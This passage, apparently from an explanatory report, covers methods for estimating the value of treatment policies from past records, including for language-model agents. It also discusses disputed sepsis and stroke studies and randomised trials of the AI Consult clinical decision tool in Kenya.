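which is the recorded outcome plus the current guess of what would follow if the target policy took over. It then fits an ordinary regression that predicts $y$ from $s$ and $a$, and the result becomes the new guess, $Q_k$. After enough rounds, the estimated policy value is the average of $Q(s,\pi(s))$ over the patients' starting situations.

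For example, the target policy for a two-day treatment might give a drug on both days, although no patient in the records received it twice. Of the patients who received it on day one, 80% were stable the next morning. Among those who received it only on day two, 90% of the stable patients and 40% of the unstable ones recovered. The algorithm starts from a guess of zero, and its first round estimates the day-two recovery rates as 0.9 and 0.4. The second round weights those rates by the shares of patients who were stable and unstable after a day-one dose, which gives an estimated recovery rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. Importance weighting would have had no matching patients to use.

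The 80% estimate is right only if stable patients respond to the drug the same way on day two whether or not they had it on day one. If the drug loses its effect with repeated use, the estimate is too high, and nothing in these records would show it. Estimates from fitted Q evaluation therefore vary less than those from importance weighting but can be biased. The regression may be too simple for the true pattern, or it may extrapolate badly to actions that doctors rarely took. Jiang and Li note that the size of this bias is generally hard to work out from the data.

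### Combining weights with a model

The *doubly robust* estimator starts with a model's prediction and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate from one patient is

$$\hat V(s)+\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\,\big(r-\hat R(s,a)\big)$$

where $\hat R(s,a)$ is the predicted outcome of the action she received and $\hat V(s)$ is the predicted outcome under the target policy. The weight now applies only to the model's error, which is usually smaller than the outcome itself.

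A model built from other data might predict that 55% of the patients treated in the lottery recover. The table shows what each method would estimate if the lottery had selected more or fewer people for treatment, with 60% of those treated recovering each time.

| Patients treated | Recovered | Ordinary weighting | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 45% | 60% | 59% |
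| 20 | 12 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 25 | 15 | 75% | 60% | 61% |

The doubly robust estimate varies much less than the ordinary weighted estimate, even though the model is wrong by five percentage points. It would vary more with a worse model, but it would still be right on average because the lottery's probabilities are known. If the analyst has to estimate those probabilities, the doubly robust estimate is right, with enough data, if either the model or the estimated probabilities are correct.

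Jiang and Li extended the method to sequences by applying the correction at each step, starting from the last. If $D_t$ is the estimate from step $t$ onward and $\rho_t$ is the weight for that step alone,

$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\rho_t\,\big(r_t+D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big)$$

with $D_{T+1}=0$. When $\hat Q$ is zero everywhere, this reduces to per-decision importance sampling, and a good $\hat Q$ makes the estimate vary less.

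Even with a perfect $\hat Q$, the doubly robust estimate varies because patients in the same situation can respond differently to the same treatment, and the weights magnify those differences. Jiang and Li proved that if analysts assume nothing about which parts of a patient's history matter, no unbiased method can vary less than the doubly robust one does with a perfect $\hat Q$. To do better on long sequences, analysts have to accept some bias or make stronger assumptions. Thomas and Brunskill accept a little bias by dividing by the sum of the weights. They also developed MAGIC, which mixes the weighted doubly robust estimate with a purely model-based one and uses the mixture with the smallest estimated error.

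*Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found that none was consistently best. MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation came within 10% of the best result in 30% of the conditions. Fitted Q evaluation alone did so in 24%, and the best of the pure weighting methods in 5%. Every method was less accurate on long sequences. The researchers could measure the errors because they ran each target policy 10,000 times in the simulator. A hospital can't do that, so it may not know which estimator suits its own data.

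### What has to be true

All these methods depend on *overlap*. If the target policy might take an action in some situation, the historical policy must sometimes have taken it in comparable situations. If a hospital always sends pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, the weight for treating one at home would be 1/0. A learned model will still produce an estimate for that case, but only by extrapolating.

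Overlap can be poor even when agreement is high. In *A Causal Framework for Evaluating ICU Discharge Strategies*, Simha, Ortholand and colleagues (2026) studied rules for deciding when patients can leave intensive care. A very cautious rule would match doctors' decisions at almost every review, because both would usually keep the patient. But doctors would discharge nearly everyone before the rule did, so the records would contain almost no patients discharged when the rule would discharge them. Simha and colleagues therefore check agreement separately for decisions to keep and to discharge patients.

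The records must also contain all the confounders. If the invented clinic had not recorded frailty, an analyst would know only that 26% of all patients saw a doctor. Weighting by that rate would give estimates of 146 admissions per 1,000 if everyone sees a doctor and 57 if no one does. The true figures are 60 and 100, so the clinic would choose the wrong policy. A larger data set would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

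Even complete records don't help if the analyst summarises them badly. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients' conditions into 100 groups and learned a treatment policy from them. They then repeated the process four times with the same data and method, changing only the random starting point. On average, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. An analyst also has to define the actions clearly. In Simha and colleagues' data, about 12% of discharged patients returned within a day, so "discharge" sometimes meant a short break from intensive care.

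Weighting also requires the probability that the original decision-maker would take each recorded action. A computer system can log these probabilities, but doctors don't record how likely they were to choose each option, so analysts have to estimate this from the doctors' past choices. If the estimate is 10% too low at each of ten steps, the final weight is almost three times what it should be. Voloshin and colleagues found that when these estimates are poor, weighting and doubly robust methods do worse than simple model-based ones.

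### Agents that act in free text

An AI agent built on a language model acts by writing commands, searches or messages, and it could write almost anything. Two agents may express the same decision in different words, which importance weighting treats as different actions. Small differences in probability also multiply with every word. If the target agent is 20% more likely than the historical one to write each word of a 50-word message, the message has a weight of about 9,000. Ten such messages together would have a 40-digit weight.

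*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weights spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four sets of tasks. Analysts often can't calculate the weights, because the company that provided the historical model may not disclose the model's probabilities or may have deleted the model.

In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) have a language model choose from fixed options instead of writing free text. The model reads a summary of a sepsis patient's condition, then chooses one of five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure and one of five levels of fluid. For each choice, the software keeps only the model's probabilities for the five valid answers and rescales them to add up to 1. Multiplying the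 probability of the drug level by the probability of the fluid level given that drug level gives an exact probability for each of the 25 combinations.

The complete policy draws eight suggestions from the model and picks the one that a separate program ranks highest. Its probabilities are still exact. If $F(a)$ is the chance that a single suggestion ranks no higher than $a$, and $F^-(a)$ the chance that it ranks lower, the policy picks $a$ with probability

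$$F(a)^8-F^-(a)^8$$

For example, if the top-ranked treatment has a 10% chance of appearing in each of eight suggestions, the policy picks it with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%.

Knowing the exact probability that a new policy would choose each treatment doesn't ensure that doctors often made the same choices, and the analyst still has to estimate the doctors' probabilities. On a scale from −1 to 1, the doubly robust estimate was 0.88 for Pei and colleagues' policy and 0.67 for the doctors. But the same method gave −1.50 for choosing treatments at random, which is below the lowest possible score, while fitted Q evaluation gave 0.40 for random choice. The researchers also capped the weight at each step, and for their policy the cap applied to almost half the steps. They acknowledge that the effective sample size was low. The estimated advantage over doctors is therefore weak evidence that patients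 would do better under the policy.

*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list of 25 treatments, and its estimates also conflict. When Gemini 3 Flash could consult a simulator before choosing a treatment, its doubly robust score fell from 8.2 to 4.1, but its weighted importance sampling score rose from 9.1 to 10.0. A hospital could not tell from these figures whether to provide the simulator. A fixed list also suits only some tasks, because nobody could list in advance every edit that a software agent might need to make.

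The other solution is to simulate what would happen under the new policy. Simha and colleagues use past records to fit statistical models of how 18 patient measurements change every 12 hours and of the risk of death during and after intensive care. They then apply a discharge rule to simulated patients and calculate the average death rate and length of stay.

Liu and colleagues built a simulator, called a *world model*, for agents that read and write text. It learns from recorded trajectories how an environment, such as a shopping website, responds to an agent's actions. The new agent sees a simulated page and writes an action, the world model generates the next page, and they alternate until the task ends. Another part of the system predicts the reward, and the estimated policy value is the average over many runs. This method does not require knowing the historical model's probabilities.

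Many text simulators write each page word by word, so an early mistake affects the rest of the page. Liu and colleagues instead represent the page as a list of numbers and generate it all at once, starting with random noise and gradually removing the noise. A small adapter converts the result into a form the agent can read. They trained the representation on how the environment behaves, because two pages that differ only by the word "not" can look similar but lead to very different results.

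At each step, the system also steers the simulation toward futures containing actions the new agent would be likely to take. This improved test results but is hard to justify in principle. A real website's response to a click doesn't depend on what the agent will do later, so the steering could make the simulated site behave differently from the real one.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues took agents for answering questions, running simulated science experiments, doing household tasks and shopping online. They made five versions of each agent by replacing a different share of its actions, from none to all, with random ones. They then compared each method's ranking of the versions with the true ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect match. The world model averaged 0.82 over six comparisons, against 0.48 for weighted importance sampling and 0.10 for fitted Q evaluation. Ordinary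 importance sampling averaged −0.61, so it tended to rank the worse versions first.

The world model is the most promising of these methods for free text, but the test was fairly easy. Most comparisons ranked five versions of one agent that differed only in how often they acted at random. Agents being considered for real use are likely to be closer in quality, which makes them harder to rank. The results are also uncertain because there were so few versions, and in one comparison the 95% interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. A correct ranking doesn't show whether the best agent is good enough to use, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether the estimated values were accurate.

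*OTROPE* (2026) proposes an alternative that matches the new model's responses to recorded ones with known scores, without needing probabilities or a simulator. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two sets of items with the smallest total distance between them. This makes sense if similar responses have similar consequences, which may not be true for an agent that runs commands. A command that deletes a test database and one that deletes the customer database can differ by one word.

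A world model also needs overlap. If no agent in the records ever deleted the customer database, the model has no examples of what happens next, so it may generate an ordinary page and let the simulated task continue.

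## How far can estimates from old records be trusted?

Without a simulator, a hospital must judge an estimate of a new policy's value by indirect signs. Most of the debate over these signs has been about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors disagree about how to treat it, and researchers can access MIMIC-III, a large database of intensive care records.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced a system that chooses doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The system drew on the records of 96,000 American patients, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and sorted the patient's condition at each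 step into one of 750 states. From the records, they estimated how likely a patient was to move from one state to another after each combination of doses. They could then calculate which doses led to the highest expected score, on a scale from −100 to +100 that reflected survival for 90 days.

The AI's policy had a reliably higher estimated value than the doctors' policy under weighted importance sampling. In a second set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI would have chosen. This second result is weak evidence, because Gottesman and colleagues had found the same pattern for policies that chose doses at random or never treated anyone.

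In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter and colleagues (2019) disputed the first result too. They built their own version of the system with data from 5,366 patients. In most of their runs, a policy of never giving either drug had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the estimate for never treating comes from the healthiest patients, because weighting discards every patient who received a drug. They argued that the estimate for the AI's policy can't have the same fault, because on average the AI gives more vasopressor than doctors do.

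Weighting should correct for the fact that healthier patients get fewer drugs. If a weighted estimate rates giving no drugs above ordinary care, the weighting has probably failed to make that correction. The same failure could affect the estimate for a policy with higher doses, because the patients whose care matched the AI's choices may also have been unusual in some other way.

The developers' objections to Jeter and colleagues' data were stronger. All 5,366 patients had received both drugs, and the experiment used a different model, so it didn't show how the original system would behave. The developers also had a good reason to score survival rather than the short-term goals that Jeter and colleagues had stressed, such as adequate blood pressure. Treatments that improve blood pressure or urine output can make long-term survival worse.

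Two of their other arguments are less conclusive. They simulated 2.5 million patients with their model and got a death rate of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the records. But the simulated patients were treated under the doctors' policy, and the dispute is about what would happen under a different one. They also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended doses more than 5% of the time. But if doctors choose them 5% of the time at every step, only one patient in 8,000 receives them for three steps in a row, and the average stay lasted more than 14 steps.

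Jeter and colleagues also objected that four-hour steps are too long to capture rapid changes in a patient's condition. The developers agreed that the steps were coarse and called them a compromise. Four-hour steps still became the convention, and ten of the 13 studies listed in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) used only that length, including the one by Jeter and colleagues. When Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours, the best policies overall came from one- and two-hour steps, although the pattern changed with the training method. They ranked the policies by weighted importance sampling, so their comparison depends on the kind of estimate that was in dispute. Shorter steps also make each trajectory longer, which makes that estimate less precise.

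Neither side thought the system should treat patients yet. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that it was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and that doctors would have to test it prospectively first.

### How severity can enter the outcome score

The AI Clinician dispute was mainly about which patients receive weight, whereas *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found a problem in how researchers score outcomes. The study covered 44,894 stroke patients admitted since April 2018, drawn from a registry of 20 South Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six options for preventing another stroke, mostly combinations of anti-clotting drugs with or without a statin. It made one decision in the acute phase and another at discharge. The main outcome was the patient's score three months later on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

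Rhee trained a policy on these records and used fitted Q evaluation to compare it with the doctors' policy. The new policy appeared better by 0.0069 (p = 0.048) on a score based on the Rankin scale, and by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when the score also penalised early deterioration, defined as a clear worsening of the patient's condition within 72 hours. One Rankin point equals 0.167 in these units, so even the larger gain is only about 0.06 of a point.

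Part of the apparent gain came from how ill patients were when they arrived. Suppose mildly affected patients end up with an average Rankin score of 1 and severely affected ones with 4, whichever of two drugs they take. Suppose also that the two groups are the same size, and doctors give the first drug to 80% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones. Patients on the first drug then average 1.6 and those on the second average 3.4. If a model only partly adjusts for severity, some of that difference will appear as a benefit of the first drug.

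To remove the effect of severity, Rhee predicted each patient's Rankin score from information available before treatment and counted only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. In the invented example, that difference averages zero for both drugs. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early deterioration the same way.

| Outcome score | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
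| Rankin score at three months | +0.0069 | 0.0001 to 0.014 |
| The same, with severity removed | +0.0033 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
| Rankin score and penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.006 to 0.014 |
| The same, with severity removed from the Rankin score only | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| The same, with severity removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.002 to 0.007 |
| Rankin score at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | 0.006 to 0.020 |
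| The same, with severity removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to 0.004 |

When severity was removed from both parts of the score, the gain fell from 0.0101 to 0.0025 (p = 0.29). In principle, it should not have changed, because both policies start with the same patients. Subtracting a prediction made before treatment lowers both values equally and doesn't alter which treatment is best. A change this large suggests that the algorithm or the evaluation had counted severity as an effect of treatment. In the three-month comparison, part of the drop could have another cause, because the adjusted score also left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for excellent recovery. The one-year comparison doesn't have this problem, since both of its final scores use only the Rankin scale, and its gain disappeared completely.

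A common check for confounding, the *E-value*, did not reveal the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The gain of 0.0101 had an E-value of about 18, which normally means that only an implausibly strong unrecorded factor could account for it. But severity was recorded, and the E-value doesn't cover a recorded factor that a model has failed to separate from the effect of treatment. The E-value is also hard to interpret here because Rhee had to convert the gain into a risk ratio and used a non-standard method that divides the gain by its standard error. With this method, a tiny gain can have a large E-value just because the estimate is precise.

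Other analyses of the registry support Rhee's conclusion. The apparent benefit of a simpler method, which didn't use reinforcement learning, fell by 75% to 90% when Rhee removed severity. None of the treatment comparisons showed significantly fewer repeat ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked artery).

The study has clear limits. Its only author, Rhee, works for a medical AI company. The registry covers only specialist hospitals in one country, which follow guidelines closely and so leave little room to improve care. About 98% of the recorded features were the same at both decisions, so the policy had little change over time to exploit. The adjustment may also have removed up to 27% of any real benefit, although allowing for that would raise the adjusted three-month gain only to about 0.0045. The p-values are probably too small because they come from 15 overlapping runs on the same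 patients. The study shows convincingly that severity can produce an apparent gain, but it does not show how often this has happened elsewhere.

### A large gain based on very few patients

Pei and colleagues' language-model policy for sepsis has a much larger estimated gain. On their scale, survival counts as 1 and death as −1, and both move slightly toward zero as a stay gets longer. For 500 test patients, the policy's value was 0.214 higher than the doctors' by a doubly robust estimate (95% interval, 0.091 to 0.300) and about 0.12 higher by fitted Q evaluation.

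Stays in the test data lasted about ten steps on average. If stays remained that long, the larger estimate of the policy's value, 0.881, would mean that only about 2% of patients died, compared with 15% in the records. It is hard to believe that different doses of fluid and vasopressor could save so many people.

The weights help explain how such a figure can arise. The effective sample size was 1.9 patients out of 500, and a single patient accounted for two-thirds of the total weight, so the estimate depends heavily on the fitted models. The 95% interval still looks narrow because the researchers resampled the same patients and kept those models fixed, which leaves out the uncertainty from training the models.

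Pei and colleagues also tested the policy on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing. This time they blended each policy with the doctors' usual choices so that no patient's weight could grow more than twentyfold at any step. The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random treatment, blended the same way, had the same estimated value as the doctors' policy. Either the blending made all the policies too similar to the doctors' or the test could not distinguish good treatment from bad.

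The researchers write that their values are not treatment effects or changes in mortality, that unrecorded clinical factors may have affected them, and that any clinical use would first require a prospective evaluation. They also got almost the same doubly robust value when they replaced the language model with a small conventional network, so the result is not evidence that language models choose better doses than other methods.

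### The winner's curse

An estimate can also be too high because researchers chose the policy that did best on the same records. Suppose ten drugs each cure half of all patients, and a hospital has tried each one on 100 people. By chance, the drug with the best record will have cured about 58 of them, on average. If the hospital chooses that drug and quotes its record, it overstates the cure rate by about eight percentage points. This error is called the *winner's curse*. Trying the chosen drug on new patients would give an estimate of about 50%.

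A policy chooses a treatment for every kind of patient, and each choice favours treatments whose benefit the model has overestimated. This can inflate the policy's estimated value. Rhee's stroke study compared two ways of estimating that value over about 450 training runs. Estimates from the Q function that chose the treatments were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q evaluation, which uses a separate function. Fitted Q evaluation can also be wrong, so these ratios don't measure the exact error.

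Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, looked for the problem in ten years of papers in the journal *Management Science*. They had a language model screen 875 abstracts and then read 111 papers themselves. In 55 of these papers, researchers had learned a policy from data and reported its benefit. In 53 of the 55, they had calculated the benefit with a predictive model, and in 35 they had used the same model that chose the policy. None of the 53 used data from a randomised trial. The survey covers one journal and only papers whose abstracts reported a gain, so the problem may be less common elsewhere.

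Nearly half of the 53 papers cited the model's accuracy to support their estimates. That accuracy is measured case by case on people who received the old treatments, so it can be excellent even if the model is badly wrong about treatments that few of them received. Another way to support an estimate is to train a second model on separate data and score the policy with it. This would work for the ten drugs, but Bastani and colleagues prove that it can fail when a policy matches treatments to individuals.

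In their example, restated here with refugees and two cities, a refugee's chance of finding work depends on her skills and not on the city, but nearly everyone in the records went to city B. The records therefore show little about how much skills matter in city A. Most statistical methods avoid extreme predictions where data are scarce, and here the model halves the effect of skills in city A. For a woman whose skills put her 20 points below average, the model predicts a chance 20 points below average in city B but only 10 points below in city A. The policy therefore sends her to A, for an estimated gain of 10 points. A second model, trained on different refugees, also halves the effect of skills in city A, so it appears to confirm the gain.

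Bastani and colleagues simulated refugee resettlement in the United States, with 43 locations and 33,000 past cases, so that no reassignment could raise total employment. Using the type of model that earlier researchers had used for real refugees, they still estimated a gain of about 60%. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can produce estimates of that size when there is no gain, but it doesn't show that the published gains are false.

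The researchers mainly recommend returning to weighting or a doubly robust estimate, using people left out of the training data. If the assignment probabilities are known, a poor model can't bias either one. However, few people's actual assignments match the policy's choices. With 43 equally large locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match. The researchers therefore also suggest looking for a policy whose gain is large and certain enough to detect, or limiting how complicated the policy can be.

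Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by estimating the gains again with weighting and several doubly robust methods. Some of them had done the earlier work that the simulation imitated, and they had seen the criticism before its publication. The gains were similar in size every time and statistically significant in most cases, which is good evidence that the winner's curse did not create the whole gain. But the new estimates still come from records and would be wrong if those records left out an important confounder.

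### What to check before believing an estimate

One of the most useful checks on an estimation method is to apply it to policies whose value is roughly known. Jeter and colleagues did this with the policy of never treating anyone. A policy that copies doctors is an even better test because its value should be close to theirs. Pei and colleagues tested a language model trained only to copy doctors' doses. The doubly robust method estimated the model's value at −0.11 and the doctors' at 0.67, while fitted Q evaluation gave the two almost the same value, 0.58 and 0.57. The doubly robust method was therefore unreliable for a policy very close to ordinary care, which is a reason to doubt its estimate for a less familiar one.

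The effective sample size also helps a reader judge how far to trust an estimate. Rhee treats 10% of the original sample as the minimum for relying on weighted estimates, and recent medical studies fall far below it. The figures in the last row of the table are from a sepsis study by Lee and colleagues, as cited by Pei and colleagues.

| Policy | Patients or admissions | Effective sample size | Share |
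|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke policy, ordinary Rankin score | 44,894 | 94 | 0.21% |
| Stroke policy, severity removed | 44,894 | about 1,100 | 2.5% |
| Language-model sepsis policy | 500 | 1.9 | 0.4% |
| Conventional network that copies doctors | 500 | 2.5 | 0.5% |
| Lee and colleagues' sepsis policy | 2,531 | 3.3 | 0.13% |

The share of patients remaining matters less than whether there are enough of them to detect a gain of the reported size. With 94 patients, an average Rankin score has a margin of error of about 0.34 points. The stroke policy's first estimated gain was equivalent to about 0.04 points, too small for weighting to detect, so Rhee relied on fitted Q evaluation instead. According to Rhee, the original AI Clinician paper reported neither an effective sample size nor an estimate by fitted Q evaluation.

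Missing outcomes alone can bias an estimate. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film website whose users rate only the films they like. Even if most people enjoy comedies and few enjoy horror films, the ratings for both may be nearly all five stars, and a policy that recommends horror to everyone will then look as good as one that recommends comedies. The paper proves that the usual estimates remain sound if recorded information explains which outcomes are missing. They can be biased if the outcome itself affects whether it is recorded, and nobody can tell from the records alone which situation applies. In the stroke study, Rhee left out about 4,900 patients who had no three-month score. Their strokes had been more severe on average, so the results may not hold for the sickest patients.

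It also matters how many versions the researchers tried. Rhee tested 14 outcome scores, and with that many attempts a p-value of 0.048 is unremarkable, although the result with a p-value of 0.0002 would still pass a standard correction. An earlier comparison of five types of algorithm on a single score found no gain for any of them. Rhee reports all this, but a paper that described only the best version would look much more convincing than it should.

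### Comparing estimates with live results

The most direct test is to publish the estimate, then adopt the policy and check whether the results match. None of these sepsis, stroke or refugee papers reports such a test. Bastani and colleagues say that agencies in several countries have used matching algorithms to place thousands of refugees, but the disputed gains are all estimates from past placements.

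Estimates from old records are much easier to check in online recommendation, where the software can log the probability of each choice and a click comes within seconds. Suppose a news site has shown each of 100,000 visitors one of ten articles at random. A new policy would have made the same choice for about 10,000 of them, and 400 of those visitors clicked. The estimated click rate is 4%, with a 95% interval from 3.6% to 4.4%. The site then uses the policy for 10,000 new visitors. A click rate of 3.9% would agree with the estimate, while a rate of 3% would mean something was wrong or readers' interests had changed. But even many accurate estimates for single, logged decisions like these would not show that estimates for a long course of sepsis treatment are accurate.

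In medicine, researchers can first test a policy's advice on doctors without changing any patient's care. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes a study in which critical care physicians made treatment decisions with AI advice. Experts had rated the possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor for each case, and the researchers counted how often the physicians chose the best-rated one. Unlike weighting, expert ratings can cover doses that no patient in the records received, but a score based on them is still a per-case accuracy metric.

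Testing the effect on patients requires a trial, and the number of patients it needs depends on how accurate the estimate is. If Pei and colleagues' policy really cut deaths from 15% to 2%, a trial with about 70 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it cut them only to 13%, still a valuable improvement, each group would need about 4,700 patients for the same chance.

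## Do more accurate diagnoses lead to better outcomes in trials?

A randomised trial avoids the main weakness of old records because it assigns patients or clinicians to the new system at random. It can also show whether better advice improves patients' health. Such trials are still rare for tools built on language models. In one of the first, clinicians made better decisions, but their patients' outcomes did not clearly change.

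### From output to outcome

Suppose an AI tool reads the notes from 1,000 clinic visits and correctly spots 50 mistakes. For a warning to improve a patient's outcome, a clinician has to see it, believe it and act on it, usually before the patient leaves. The patient then needs access to a treatment that works. The mistake also has to be one that would have affected the outcome, because many people recover whatever the clinician does.

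Suppose a tool spots 50 mistakes and issues a warning for each. If clinicians see 80% of the warnings and act on 60% of those, they correct 24 mistakes. If three-quarters of these patients can get the right treatment, 18 receive it. If one in nine of those 18 would otherwise have come to harm, the tool prevents harm to two people. Spotting 60 mistakes instead of 50 would raise that number only to 2.4, while persuading clinicians to act on all 50 warnings would raise it to about 4.

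### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with three years of academic training see most of the patients. Its tool, AI Consult, sends an officer's notes to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o each time she completes an important part of the record. A green tick means the model found no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice. A red alert opens a window that she must acknowledge, but she can still ignore the advice.

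NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a case in which this worked. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment.

In early 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, looked for errors in the notes from 5,666 visits. After a month's induction, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval, 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). OpenAI funded the study,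 and several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. In the group with AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients responded.

A trial designed to measure patients' outcomes began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Family physicians who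 did not know which group a patient was in decided which cases counted as treatment failures.

| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Hospital admission or death | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| New diagnosis of hypertension | 4.7% | 5.5% | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.08) |
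| Started treatment after that diagnosis | 17% | 24% | 0.68 (0.37 to 1.23) |
| Tested for diabetes, among those at risk | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.84 (0.56 to 1.26) |

The physicians also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan, and each result is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In the main result, treatment failure was slightly more common in the group with AI Consult (102 cases, against 94 in the other group), yet the adjusted odds ratio is below 1 and NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI Consult group but only 9% of those in the other. If treatment failed more often at such clinics for reasons unrelated to the tool, the raw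 figures would make the tool look worse than it was. The adjusted estimate is probably the better guide, but its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, that is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

### Why the outcomes may not have changed

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, and few changes to routine care are likely to halve the failure rate.

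The 2025 study suggests a more realistic figure. Its published results imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only about 4% of patients said they were not better after eight days. Most of the errors can't have made much difference to how patients felt a week later. If every treatment failure results from an error, and the errors that AI Consult prevents are as dangerous as the others, a 13% fall in errors would reduce treatment failure from 2% to about 1.75%. The trial had only about a 10% chance of detecting such a change. With the same allowance for differences between officers, a trial would need about 140,000 patients for an 80% chance. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take 139,000 patients.

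The tool might do better than this calculation suggests, because red alerts are meant to catch the most dangerous errors. But Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, also expects a small effect. He points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care conditions clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly.

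Fourteen days may also be too short to show some benefits of better diagnosis. The infant's heart defect would have counted as a treatment failure only if someone had discovered the missed diagnosis within two weeks, and untreated hypertension can take years to cause a stroke. But officers with the tool made slightly fewer new hypertension diagnoses and started treatment slightly less often, so these results give no reason to expect a later benefit for hypertension. Both differences could be due to chance.

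A change in the tool is a less likely explanation. Both studies used the second version of AI Consult with GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues call the two tools almost identical. The support for clinicians changed more. In the 2025 study, Penda coached clinicians who ignored alerts and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. Treatment errors fell by 13% during the coaching but by only 4% in the month before it, and the smaller fall could have been due to chance. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. But the physicians rated care with the tool more highly, so the lack of incentives can't be the whole explanation.

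Many warnings had little effect because officers did not fully follow them. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 92% safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the officers' choice was justified in only 28% of cases.

Some warnings never reach the clinician. During the induction month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably.

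### Different judges, different results

Physicians in both Penda studies based their ratings on clinicians' notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to record missing details, and by the end of the 2025 study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. History-taking improved most, with 32% fewer errors. Some of those patients may have received better care, but for others the clinician may only have recorded more of the questions already asked.

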